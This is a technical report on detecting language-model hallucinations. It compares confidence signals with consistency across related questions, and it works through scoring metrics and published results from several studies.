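# Whether consistency signals add error-detection power beyond model confidence

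## The signals being compared and how they are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions by generating text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Wrong answers usually read as fluently as right ones, so researchers have devised many scores that estimate, without an answer key, how likely an answer is to be wrong. This work is called uncertainty quantification, and one of its main uses is catching hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. A system can use such a score to withhold an answer or pass it to a person for checking.

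Many of these scores measure confidence in a single answer to a single question: the probability the model gave the answer, the confidence it states when asked, or how often it repeats the answer. Other scores come from asking the model further questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and then that the capital is inland, anyone who knows Sydney is on the coast can tell that at least one answer is wrong. Further questions take time and money, however, and the same model answers them, so the question is whether adding a consistency score to confidence improves the prediction of errors.

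Researchers use the word "consistency" in two ways. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, use it for similarity among repeated answers to one prompt, which Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, calls "self-consistency". Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, uses "consistency checks" for follow-up questions about an earlier answer. In this report, *sample agreement* is the share of repeated samples on the same prompt that give the same answer, and it counts as a form of confidence. *Related-question consistency* is how well an answer fits the model's answers to different questions that bear on it. "Consistency" on its own means related-question consistency.

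### Confidence signals on one wrong answer

Suppose a model is asked "Which city is the capital of Australia?" and answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". The formulas below come from the literature, but the numbers are illustrative.

Token probability costs almost nothing, since the model computes it anyway. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the standard form, in which the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

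p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If the model gives "Syd" a probability of 0.82 and then "ney" 0.99, the product is 0.81. Long answers get small products merely because they are long, and a common remedy is the geometric mean per token, here 0.90. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, look only at the first token that carries content. Their score is

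first-token confidence = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, of the K = 100 likeliest tokens at that position, rescaled to sum to one. It runs from 0, when the probability is spread evenly, to 1, when a single token has all of it. With 0.82 on "Syd", 0.17 on "Can" and 0.01 on one other token, H is 0.51 and the score is 0.89.

Verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes when asked. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) explained a scale from 0 to 100 and asked "what confidence score do you have in your answer?" A reply of 95 becomes 0.95. Ding averages ten such ratings, which smooths out some of the randomness in any one reply. Pawitan and Holmes found that token probability only partly explained the stated score in the three 2024 models they tested, so the score should not be treated as a measure of token probability.

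P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when it is shown a question and its own proposed answer and asked to choose between "True" and "False". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. If "True" gets 0.72 and "False" 0.24, with the rest on other tokens, dividing 0.72 by the sum of the two gives a score of 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues also tried listing five of the model's own samples before asking, which improved results on short-answer tasks. But the prompt then also shows how far the samples agree, so this version of P(True) partly reflects sample agreement.

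To measure sample agreement, the system asks the same question K times with some randomness switched on. Ding divides the count of the most common answer by K. Gabriel and Wang take the share of ten samples that match the greedy answer, which the model produces by picking the most likely token at every step. If nine samples are Sydney and one is Canberra, both rules give 0.9, provided the greedy answer is also Sydney. When the greedy and majority answers differ, the two rules score different answers, so researchers have to choose which answer to judge before comparing signals.

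Counting identical strings would treat "Sydney" and "It is Sydney" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping samples that entail each other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) defines it as

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in meaning group c. A simpler variant, which *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes, uses the share of samples in each group, so that nine against one comes to 0.33. Unanimity scores 0 and ten different answers score 2.30; higher values mean less confidence. Even meaning groups are awkward for summaries or database queries, where samples overlap without being equivalent, and there Xiao and colleagues rate the similarity of each pair of samples between 0 and 1 and aggregate the ratings.

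### Consistency across related questions

With m related questions, the simplest score is the share of them on which the model's reply is compatible with its original answer:

consistency = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) / m

where f is 1 for a reply that fits and 0 for one that conflicts. A person or a second model has to judge the fit. Much depends on what kind of question goes in.

A rewording asks the same question in other words, such as "What is Australia's capital city?", and any change in the answer counts as a conflict. If the model again answers "Sydney", there is no conflict. A rewording is as close as a related question can get to the original, so asking it is much like sampling again. The detection method in *SAC3* (2023) has a model write several versions of the question that are meant to be equivalent, then checks each against the original and drops any that differ in meaning.

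A negation asks whether an answer is false, as in "Is it true that Sydney is not the capital of Australia?" A "yes" contradicts the original answer, but it may only reflect a tendency to say yes or trouble with the word "not", so it is weaker evidence of a factual error than it looks.

An implication is a question about something that must be true if the model's answer is right. For example, Sydney is on the coast, so a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital but says the capital is inland has contradicted itself. A failed implication counts against the answer, but many wrong answers would also satisfy the implication (Melbourne is on the coast too).

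A prerequisite is a fact that must be true for an answer to be a candidate, tested by a question such as "Is Sydney in Australia?" Prerequisites are strictly speaking also implications, but they differ from other implications in that plausible wrong answers tend to satisfy them, as Sydney does here.

The last kind involves asking for a detail that only someone who knows the answer could supply. Agrawal asked models who had written the books and articles they had just cited. Models including GPT-4 often gave different author lists each time when the reference was invented, but often recalled the authors correctly when it was real. In the Australian case, one could ask several times what year Sydney became the capital. No particular year contradicts the original answer, so the evidence is whether the year keeps changing.

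"Sydney" gets a consistency score of 1/3 because it passes the rewording check but conflicts with the answers to the negation and implication questions. Every confidence signal was at least 0.75. Three different questions, such as two rewordings and the prerequisite, might well have given the same wrong answer a perfect consistency score.

One published measure needs particular care. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, surround each fact with prerequisites, logical implications and "thematic associations", which are multiple-choice questions that separate the right entity from similar ones. Their checks on these questions were thorough: a second model instance had to reach the expected answer without seeing the rationale, and at least two of three human experts had to approve. Their Neighbor-Consistency Belief score is

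(frequency of the right answer to the target) × (geometric mean of the frequencies of right answers to the neighbors)

Both factors require an answer key, so a detector could not compute the score for an unlabeled answer. On the Australian question, one sample in ten said Canberra, so the score cannot exceed 0.1 regardless of the neighbors. This limit exists because the formula already uses the fact that the model's answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues built the score to study how well correct answers hold up under misleading context, and it serves that purpose.

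The signals also differ in what the detector must be able to see.

| Signal | Score for "Sydney" | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.81 | Token probabilities |
| First-token confidence | 0.89 | Token probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.95 | Text output |
| P(True) | 0.75 | Token probabilities for the two options |
| Sample agreement | 0.90 | Text output |
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 (0 is full agreement) | Text output for the counting variant; token probabilities for the original |
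| Related-question consistency | 0.33 | Text output, related questions and a judge of fit |

Papers label this access differently. Xiao and colleagues call a method white-box if it uses token probabilities and black-box if it needs only the model's replies. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls access to token probabilities gray-box.

### Scoring a signal on ten answers

A single wrong answer can show how the signals work, but measuring how good they are requires a set of answers whose correctness is known. The table below lists ten invented answers sorted by token probability, with the Sydney answer in fifth place. The last column gives the error rate for the answers in that row and all rows above it.

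| Item | Confidence | Consistency | Answer | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | right | 0/1 = 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | right | 0/2 = 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.00 | wrong | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.00 | right | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 (Sydney) | 0.81 | 0.33 | wrong | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.33 | right | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 1.00 | right | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.67 | wrong | 3/8 = 0.38 |
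| 9 | 0.41 | 0.33 | right | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | wrong | 4/10 = 0.40 |

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The name is short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) gives as another way to calculate the same number. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC of confidence is 16/24, or 0.67. The right answer scores higher on consistency in 12 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUROC of consistency is also 16/24.

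The other measures assume that the system can abstain, answering only when the score reaches a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, the system answers five questions and gets two wrong, so coverage is 50% and risk is 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduces risk to zero but also reduces coverage to 20%. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold, and the last column of the table lists its points. An operator can fix a tolerable risk and look for the highest coverage, or fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk.

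AURC, the area under this curve, summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compute it as the average of the last column, here 2.71/10 = 0.27. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this average as an estimate of the risk to expect if the target coverage were picked at random. A perfect ranking of the same ten answers would score 0.11, and a random order would score 0.40 on average, which is the overall error rate. AURC therefore falls when a model makes fewer errors, even if its ranking is no better, so values from models of different accuracy are hard to compare.

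Confident errors weigh heavily in AURC because they stay in the answered set at almost every threshold. Luo and colleagues rewrite the sum so that each error appears once with its own weight. In the table, the error in third place contributes 1.43 of the 2.71, and the one in last place contributes 0.10.

Two details of the calculation can shift published values. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them, which changes the 0.27 to 0.25. The second detail, how ties are handled, matters more. The formula in Luo and colleagues assumes no ties, but a score built from three related questions can take only four values. In the table, five answers share a consistency of 1.00, so the system cannot go below 50% coverage without another rule for choosing among them. The two scores have the same AUROC, but at exactly 50% coverage consistency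 makes one error in five answers and confidence makes two. At 20% coverage, confidence makes no errors and consistency has no point on the curve.

### Calibration is a different property

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers, so that 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right. Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the table's ten answers are split into two bins of five, mean confidence is 0.91 in the upper bin and 0.53 in the lower, and accuracy is 0.60 in both. The gaps are 0.31 and 0.07, which average 0.19.

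Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking right answers above wrong ones. Changing the confidences in the table shows why. If all ten answers had a confidence of 0.60, calibration would be perfect, since six of the ten are right, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5. If every right answer had 0.30 and every wrong one 0.20, the ranking would be perfect but the confidence would be far too low. In practice, Pawitan and Holmes found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo stated a confidence of 100 for every answer on a set of logic questions, so these scores could not rank right answers above wrong ones.

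Kadavath and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the P(True) prompt mainly improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC. With calibrated confidence, an operator can predict the error rate at a given threshold, which a ranking alone does not allow. Sample agreement cannot be read directly as an error rate because, as Ding points out, its lowest value on four-option questions is near 1/4, even for random answers. AUROC and the risk–coverage measures are the relevant scores for telling right answers from wrong ones.

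The added value of consistency is then how much such a measure improves when a system uses consistency and confidence together instead of confidence alone. Adding the two columns of the table moves the Sydney answer down from fifth place to seventh, and it also moves the wrong answer in row 8 above the right one in row 6. The AUROC stays at 0.67, so the added value by that measure is zero, while the AURC falls slightly, from 0.271 to 0.265. A regression fitted to labeled answers might find a better weighting than a plain sum, but only if consistency still separates right from wrong among answers of similar confidence.

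## When a second signal can add information, and how to test it

Consistency can have added value only if, at some level of confidence, it changes the chance that an answer is right:

P(right | confidence, consistency) ≠ P(right | confidence)

In statistical terms, correctness and consistency must be dependent given confidence.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a limit on error detection when this dependence is missing. They study whether the stability of an image classifier's label under small changes to the picture helps to predict errors. If right and wrong predictions with the same original output respond to the changes in the same way, no score that uses both signals can have a higher AUROC than the best score from the original output alone. The proof does not depend on the inputs being pictures, so the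 same logic applies to language models.

### A check on 1,000 confident answers

A language model gives 1,000 answers, all with a confidence of 0.95, and 100 of them are wrong. A check based on related questions flags 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, or 40 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Withholding these 130 answers leaves 870, of which 60 are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 6.9%, at 87% coverage, but most of the withheld answers were right.

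The gain depends on the ratio of the flag rates for wrong and right answers. Here the check is four times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, so a flag raises the odds of error from 1:9 to 4:9. If the check instead flagged 13% of both groups, it would still withhold 130 answers, but only 13 of them would be wrong. Of the remaining 870 answers, 87 would be wrong, so the error rate would still be 10%, the same as the average result of withholding 130 answers at random.

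A check that adds no information beyond confidence can still seem to detect errors when the answers vary in confidence. The check in the next table flags 10% of high-confidence answers and 50% of low-confidence answers, whether they are right or wrong.

| Confidence | Wrong answers | Flagged | Right answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 10 | 900 | 90 |
| Low | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
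| Both | 600 | 260 (43%) | 1,400 | 340 (24%) |

Overall, the check flags wrong answers almost twice as often as right ones, but only because flags and errors are both more common at low confidence. The flag therefore adds no information about errors beyond what the confidence already provides.

Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to ordinary pictures, such as a small rotation or a little blur, and recorded how often the classifier's label stayed the same. A label flips only when a change moves the classifier's internal scores far enough to close the gap between the top two labels. The original output already contains that gap, so stability can add information only if the scores move differently for right and wrong predictions with the same gap. When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better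 than guessing.

The result changed when something had inflated the classifier's confidence. On pictures with added noise, where mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the gap's. Across 19 kinds of corruption, consistency added more where confidence was more inflated (a rank correlation of 0.88). Blurring was the most useful change on noisy pictures because it removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise. By analogy, a related question should help most when it avoids whatever made the language model confident in a wrong answer.

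### Shared errors weaken a check

A related question cannot help detect an error if the model gets both questions wrong for the same reason. Consider "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is some other city the capital of Australia?" Two answers are consistent if one is yes and the other is no. The correct answers are yes and no, but a model that gets both questions wrong answers no and yes, which is just as consistent.

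Suppose the model gets each of two questions wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both answers are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. The answers are consistent in these 82% of cases, and the chance of error in a consistent pair is 1/82, or 1.2%. Now suppose that both answers are wrong together 7% of the time. Each question is then wrong on its own in only 3% of cases, and both answers are right in 87%. The chance of error in a consistent pair rises to 7/94, or 7.4%, not much lower than the original 10%.

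In both cases, exactly one answer in an inconsistent pair is wrong, and half the time it is the first. The check flags 90% of the wrong answers to the first question when errors are independent, but only 30% when errors are shared. If the two answers were always wrong together, the check would never flag anything.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), a study of image classifiers and human observers, compares the observed overlap in errors with the overlap to expect from independent observers of the same accuracy. The comparison uses a statistic called kappa:

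kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both answers are right or both are wrong. In the example, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 complete overlap. Some errors overlap because some questions are harder than others, and confidence may already reflect that difficulty. Whether the second signal adds information therefore depends on the overlap among answers of similar confidence.

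Language models repeat the same mistakes. Ding had several people run the same models on GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test. On several questions, every person got the same wrong answer in every sample. Option order was part of the cause, because GPT-4.1 chose option D too rarely regardless of its content. Shuffling the options can expose this error, while a check that keeps them in the same order may repeat it. Ding also warns that a few GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so some confident answers marked wrong may not be model errors.

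### When sample agreement repeats the token probability

For a one-token answer, sample agreement mostly reproduces the token probability. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9. At temperature 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, each new sample is an independent draw with a 90% chance of "Yes". The share of "Yes" among K samples has an expected value of 0.9 and a standard error of

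√(p(1 − p)/K)

which is 0.095 for ten samples. All ten samples will be "Yes" about 35% of the time, so ten samples cannot reliably tell a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.97. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 takes 100 samples.

The share differs from the probability only by chance, and the difference is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Sample agreement therefore adds nothing to the full set of token probabilities in this case, although it is a useful substitute when an operator cannot see them. At other temperatures, agreement estimates a rescaled version of the same probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, a model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 will choose the first in 94% of samples.

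The equivalence breaks down when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of an answer then depends on all the lines of reasoning the model might have written:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

The token probability at the end of a response is conditional on the reasoning in that response: it is P(answer | reasoning). Suppose a model's reasoning leads to "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" the rest, and the model gives whichever conclusion it has reached a probability of 0.99. A response that answers "Yes" then has a token probability of 0.99, although only about 60% of new samples will give that answer. In this case, sample agreement contains information that the final token's probability lacks, but how much it helps on real tasks has to be measured.

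Repeated sampling draws every answer from the same prompt, so if the model almost always gives the same wrong answer, more samples will mostly repeat it. A related question has its own distribution of answers, so it can reveal a conflict that repeated sampling would miss.

### Tests of added value, from weakest to strongest

The simplest test computes a separate AUROC for each signal. This shows which signal to choose if the system can use only one, but not whether the two are better together. For example, the useless check in the table above still has an AUROC of 0.60 on the combined set. Similarly, Kalita and Singh found that label stability had an AUROC of 0.70 on its own but added only 0.001 to a model that already used confidence. A signal that is weaker overall may also catch errors that confidence misses.

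A better test is to compare right and wrong answers within a narrow band of confidence, which comes closer to holding confidence fixed. Even between 0.90 and 1, confidence varies enough to help separate right answers from wrong ones. Among predictions in that range, Kalita and Singh's combined consistency score had an AUROC of 0.69, but the gap between the top two labels had an AUROC of 0.77, so the 0.69 alone doesn't show that consistency adds information. When they divided the predictions into tenths by the size of the gap, label stability reached an AUROC of only 0.535.

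*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing the confidence scores of right and wrong responses at the same pass rate, which is the share of responses to a problem that reach the right answer. This prevents a signal from appearing to detect errors merely because it separates easy problems from hard ones. A deployed detector could not make the same adjustment, because computing the pass rate requires the answer key.

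The strongest of these tests is a nested regression, which fits two models to answers whose correctness is known:

log-odds of being right = a + b × confidence

log-odds of being right = a + b × confidence + c × consistency

The researcher then uses AUROC or AURC to compare how well the two models rank a separate set of answers. The set must be separate because an extra term can improve the fit to the original answers by chance. All wordings of a question should go into the same set, or the test will contain near-copies of the training items. The regression should also allow the effect of consistency to vary with confidence, since a consistency check might help only among confident answers.

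Even a gain on held-out items may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Kalita and Singh's consistency features raised AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when the combined model had trained on labeled examples of the same corruption. The gain was 0.002 when the model had trained on every family of corruption except noise. A combined model fitted to trivia questions could similarly fail on medical ones.

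Both systems in the comparison should also get the same number of model calls. If the consistency check asks six related questions, the confidence-only system should get six extra calls, for instance to sample the original question again. Otherwise, any gain may come from the extra computation rather than the relation between the questions. In one group of classifiers, Kalita and Singh's consistency score needed seven passes per picture and had an AUROC of 0.904, against 0.920 for confidence from a single pass. Averaging confidence over slightly altered copies of the picture raised the AUROC to 0.939, so extra passes were more useful there for improving the confidence estimate than for measuring disagreement.

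Some consistency scores, such as Xu and colleagues' Neighbor-Consistency Belief, are computed partly from the answer key, which explains part of their apparent power to detect errors. The key can also influence a score through the choice of related questions. For example, a question writer who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra may ask whether the capital is inland because that rules out Sydney. To prevent this, the writer should see the model's answer but not the key.

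Any of these tests can be inconclusive if there are too few errors. At high confidence, Kalita and Singh had about 15 errors among 600 pictures in each run. With that few, the AUROC of a continuous score with no predictive power would average 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.08, so a single run could easily produce 0.6 by chance. Sampling more responses to the same problems helps less than it seems to, because those responses are not independent. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* therefore computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole problems, not single responses.

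### Forecasting: a correlation across systems

A correlation across whole systems is weaker evidence than any of these tests. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) studied language models that estimate the probability of future events and measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

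The researchers wrote groups of logically related questions for ten checks. The negation check, for example, requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. The conditional check requires

P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B)

They measured each violation in two ways. The arbitrage measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts, and the frequentist measure compares the violation with the random error expected from a noisy but consistent forecaster. They then correlated each system's average violation with its average Brier score. The table gives some of the correlations for the arbitrage measure, where a positive number means less consistent systems tended to make worse forecasts.

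| Check | Prediction-platform questions | News-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For all ten checks together, the frequentist measure gave higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. These figures suggest that consistency could help compare forecasting systems before anyone knows the outcomes. But they come from at most 14 systems, because Paleka and colleagues listed 15 and excluded any that did worse than always answering 50%.

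More importantly, each data point is a system, not a question. Suppose a strong model makes few errors and few inconsistent forecasts, while a weak model makes many of both. Consistency then identifies the better model even if, within each model, inconsistent forecasts are no less accurate than consistent ones. This is the same problem as in the table of high- and low-confidence answers, with models in place of confidence bands. Paleka and colleagues say that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. They found that the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

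Caspar Oesterheld removed some of this confounding in a preliminary experiment by keeping the model fixed and varying its prompt and temperature. Models rated critiques on philosophical and other conceptual topics, and he checked whether their ratings changed when he reworded the critiques. Across 32 models, inconsistency correlated at 0.38 with errors in the ratings, after he removed one outlier. A commenter on his post noted that consistency under rewording rises with general ability. With the model fixed, the correlation was 0.24 across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano, and 0.03 across 105 for Claude Haiku 3. Even in these comparisons, each data point is a combination of prompt and temperature rather than a single rating, so the experiment does not test whether an inconsistent rating is more likely to be wrong.

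In their main text, Paleka and colleagues do not report how inconsistency correlates with error on individual questions. The closest evidence is an experiment that repairs GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting each original forecast toward the value that would make the set consistent. One round of repair using negation worsened the Brier score on the news questions from 0.185 to 0.204, even though violations of the negation check fell by two thirds. Repair using a rewording improved the score to 0.176, but this method averages two forecasts on a log-odds scale, and averaging two forecasts for the original wording might have done as well. The researchers concluded that repair did not reliably improve accuracy. The experiment does not directly test error detection, because an inconsistency can correctly signal a bad forecast without showing which way to move it.

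*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, reports better results from the company's own repair method. A reviewing model looks for forecasts that make little sense together, even if they break no law of probability. One example is an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine alongside a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Across nine agents, the amount of repair an agent needed had a rank correlation of 0.85 with its inaccuracy, but this result is open to the same objection about general ability. The effect of the repairs is more informative. All nine agents' Brier scores improved, four of the improvements were statistically significant, and the average gain on the forecasts that changed was 0.0048. FutureSearch does not compare these gains with those from giving the agents the same amount of extra computation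 without the consistency review.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to related questions. Adjusting the probabilities just enough to make them consistent reduced the Brier score by 2.8%. Averaging ten separate forecasts for the original question helped more, reducing it by 6.6%. The best method reduced it by 9.3%, using a second model that was trained on past outcomes and read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. In this experiment, most of the benefit of related questions therefore came from the forecaster's reasoning about them, and little from the consistency of the probabilities.

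## Comparisons of sample agreement with token probability and stated confidence

A test of added value needs a strong confidence baseline. Sample agreement is usually the candidate that requires the most computation, because it takes five, ten or even fifty extra answers. If a single pass already provides most of the information gained from repeated sampling, then error detection based on related questions has to outperform single-pass confidence to show added value.

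### Short factual answers

Gabriel and Wang asked three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. They computed first-token confidence from the greedy answer, then drew ten more samples at a temperature of 0.7. They used a separate model, trained to recognize when one text entails another, to identify which samples meant the same as the greedy answer. The share that did is their main measure of sample agreement. The table gives the AUROC of each signal, and the last column gives the gain from adding agreement to the first-token score.

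| Questions | Model | First token | Sample agreement | Verbalized confidence | Gain from adding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 | 0.017 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 | 0.009 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 | 0.012 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 | 0.019 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 | 0.045 |
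| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.024 |
| Mean | | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 | 0.021 |

The first-token score is higher than sample agreement's in all six rows, but the difference is statistically significant in only three. Gabriel and Wang therefore claim only that it matches agreement. Part of the difference may also be noise in the agreement scores, since ten samples allow only eleven values. Even if the two methods perform equally well, the first-token score is preferable because it needs one generated answer, while agreement needs eleven.

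The last column measures added value more directly, using a logistic regression on both signals. Adding agreement to the first-token score improves AUROC by only 0.021 on average. The main text mentions no separate test set, but a regression with two signals and 1,000 answers is unlikely to overfit much.

Agreement probably adds something because the first token is only the start of an answer. A model may give "John" a high probability as the start of a name but spread its probability across many surnames. The first-token score is then high even though the sampled answers disagree. Gabriel and Wang suggest that sampling reveals more on TriviaQA because the answers are longer and more varied, and the gains are larger there. The largest gain, for Mistral on TriviaQA, came where the two signals were least correlated, at 0.54. But Mistral on PopQA had the next lowest correlation, 0.59, and the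 smallest gain, so a second signal can differ considerably from confidence in ways that have little to do with errors.

Gabriel and Wang did not test the probability of the whole answer or P(True), and the choice of single-pass score can matter a great deal. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five small open models on multiple-choice questions. He scored each option by the summed or average log-probability of its tokens and took the winning option's share as the confidence. He then asked the same model whether its answer was true, as in P(True). For Qwen2.5 7B, how useful this self-check appeared depended heavily on the baseline it was compared with.

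| AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B | Averaged log-probability | Summed log-probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |

The self-check does better than the averaged score on both sets. It does better than the summed score on the science questions but worse on the misconceptions. The comparison with the summed score is not quite direct, because summing sometimes selects a different option and Phalod judges each score on the answers it selects. In the smallest model, TinyLlama, the self-check had an AUROC of 0.363 on the misconceptions, so it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones.

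Phalod did not include sampling, but its lesson also applies to studies that do. A study that compared sampling only with averaged token probabilities could credit sampling with a gain that summing the same probabilities would have provided without any sampling.

### Grouping samples by meaning

Grouping samples by meaning, as semantic entropy does, makes little difference when answers are short. In Gabriel and Wang's experiment, agreement by meaning had a mean AUROC of 0.793, and agreement by text, after minor normalization, had a mean AUROC of 0.791.

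Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, report a similar near-tie between semantic entropy and their own score, answer instability, which is the entropy of a model's final answers across five samples. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions about format or wording. The two scores had the same AUROC for Sonnet (0.799) and Haiku (0.750). Answer instability had the higher AUROC for GPT-4o mini (0.793 against 0.766) and GPT-4o (0.643 against 0.609), but with heavily overlapping intervals.

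The two scores were almost certain to be similar because both use the same five samples, count 26 and 26.00 as one answer, and compare multiple-choice replies by letter. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are functionally equivalent on such tasks. The near-tie is therefore no evidence about semantic entropy on free text, where one fact can be worded in many ways. The experiment also does not show that sampling was necessary, since it includes no token probabilities.

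Answer instability had an AUROC of 0.963 on the format and wording instructions, 0.656 on multiple choice and 0.680 on mathematics. The two lower figures are the ones that matter. For an instruction such as listing three colors as a JSON array, the program records only whether each sample complied, so the five "answers" it compares are already verdicts of right or wrong. A system that can run this check can test its output directly and doesn't need a confidence score.

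Across all tasks, the five samples were unanimous for 421 of the 520 majority answers, and 40 of those 421 (9.5%) were wrong. Of the other 99, 61 (62%) were wrong, so any disagreement was a strong sign of error. But all five samples agreed on 40 of the 101 wrong answers. A wrong answer that a model repeats across samples of the same prompt is called a *self-consistent error*. When every sample repeats it, no measure of agreement, including answer instability, can distinguish it from a unanimous right answer.

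### When agreement is close to its maximum

Self-consistent errors were far more common in Ding's audit, which used harder questions. In a graduate course, 53 participants ran three sizes of GPT-4.1 on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew 50 samples per question in each run, 265,000 in all. Ding measured the rank correlation between sample agreement and whether the majority answer was right. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the twelve combinations of model, prompt and test.

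These correlations are easier to compare with other studies as AUROCs. When the outcome is simply right or wrong, a rank correlation ρ implies that

AUROC ≤ 0.5 + ρ / √(12 p(1 − p))

where p is the share of right answers and the two sides are equal if no scores are tied. The lowest correlation, for the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA, corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.62. The highest, for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, corresponds to at most 0.87.

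The GPQA results show what happens as agreement rises. "High agreement" here means that at least 80% of the samples gave the majority answer.

| Model on GPQA | Mean agreement | Rank correlation | Error rate, all questions | Share with high agreement | Error rate at high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 0.21 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.35 | 48% | 62% | 36% |
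| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in steps | 0.79 | 0.38 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

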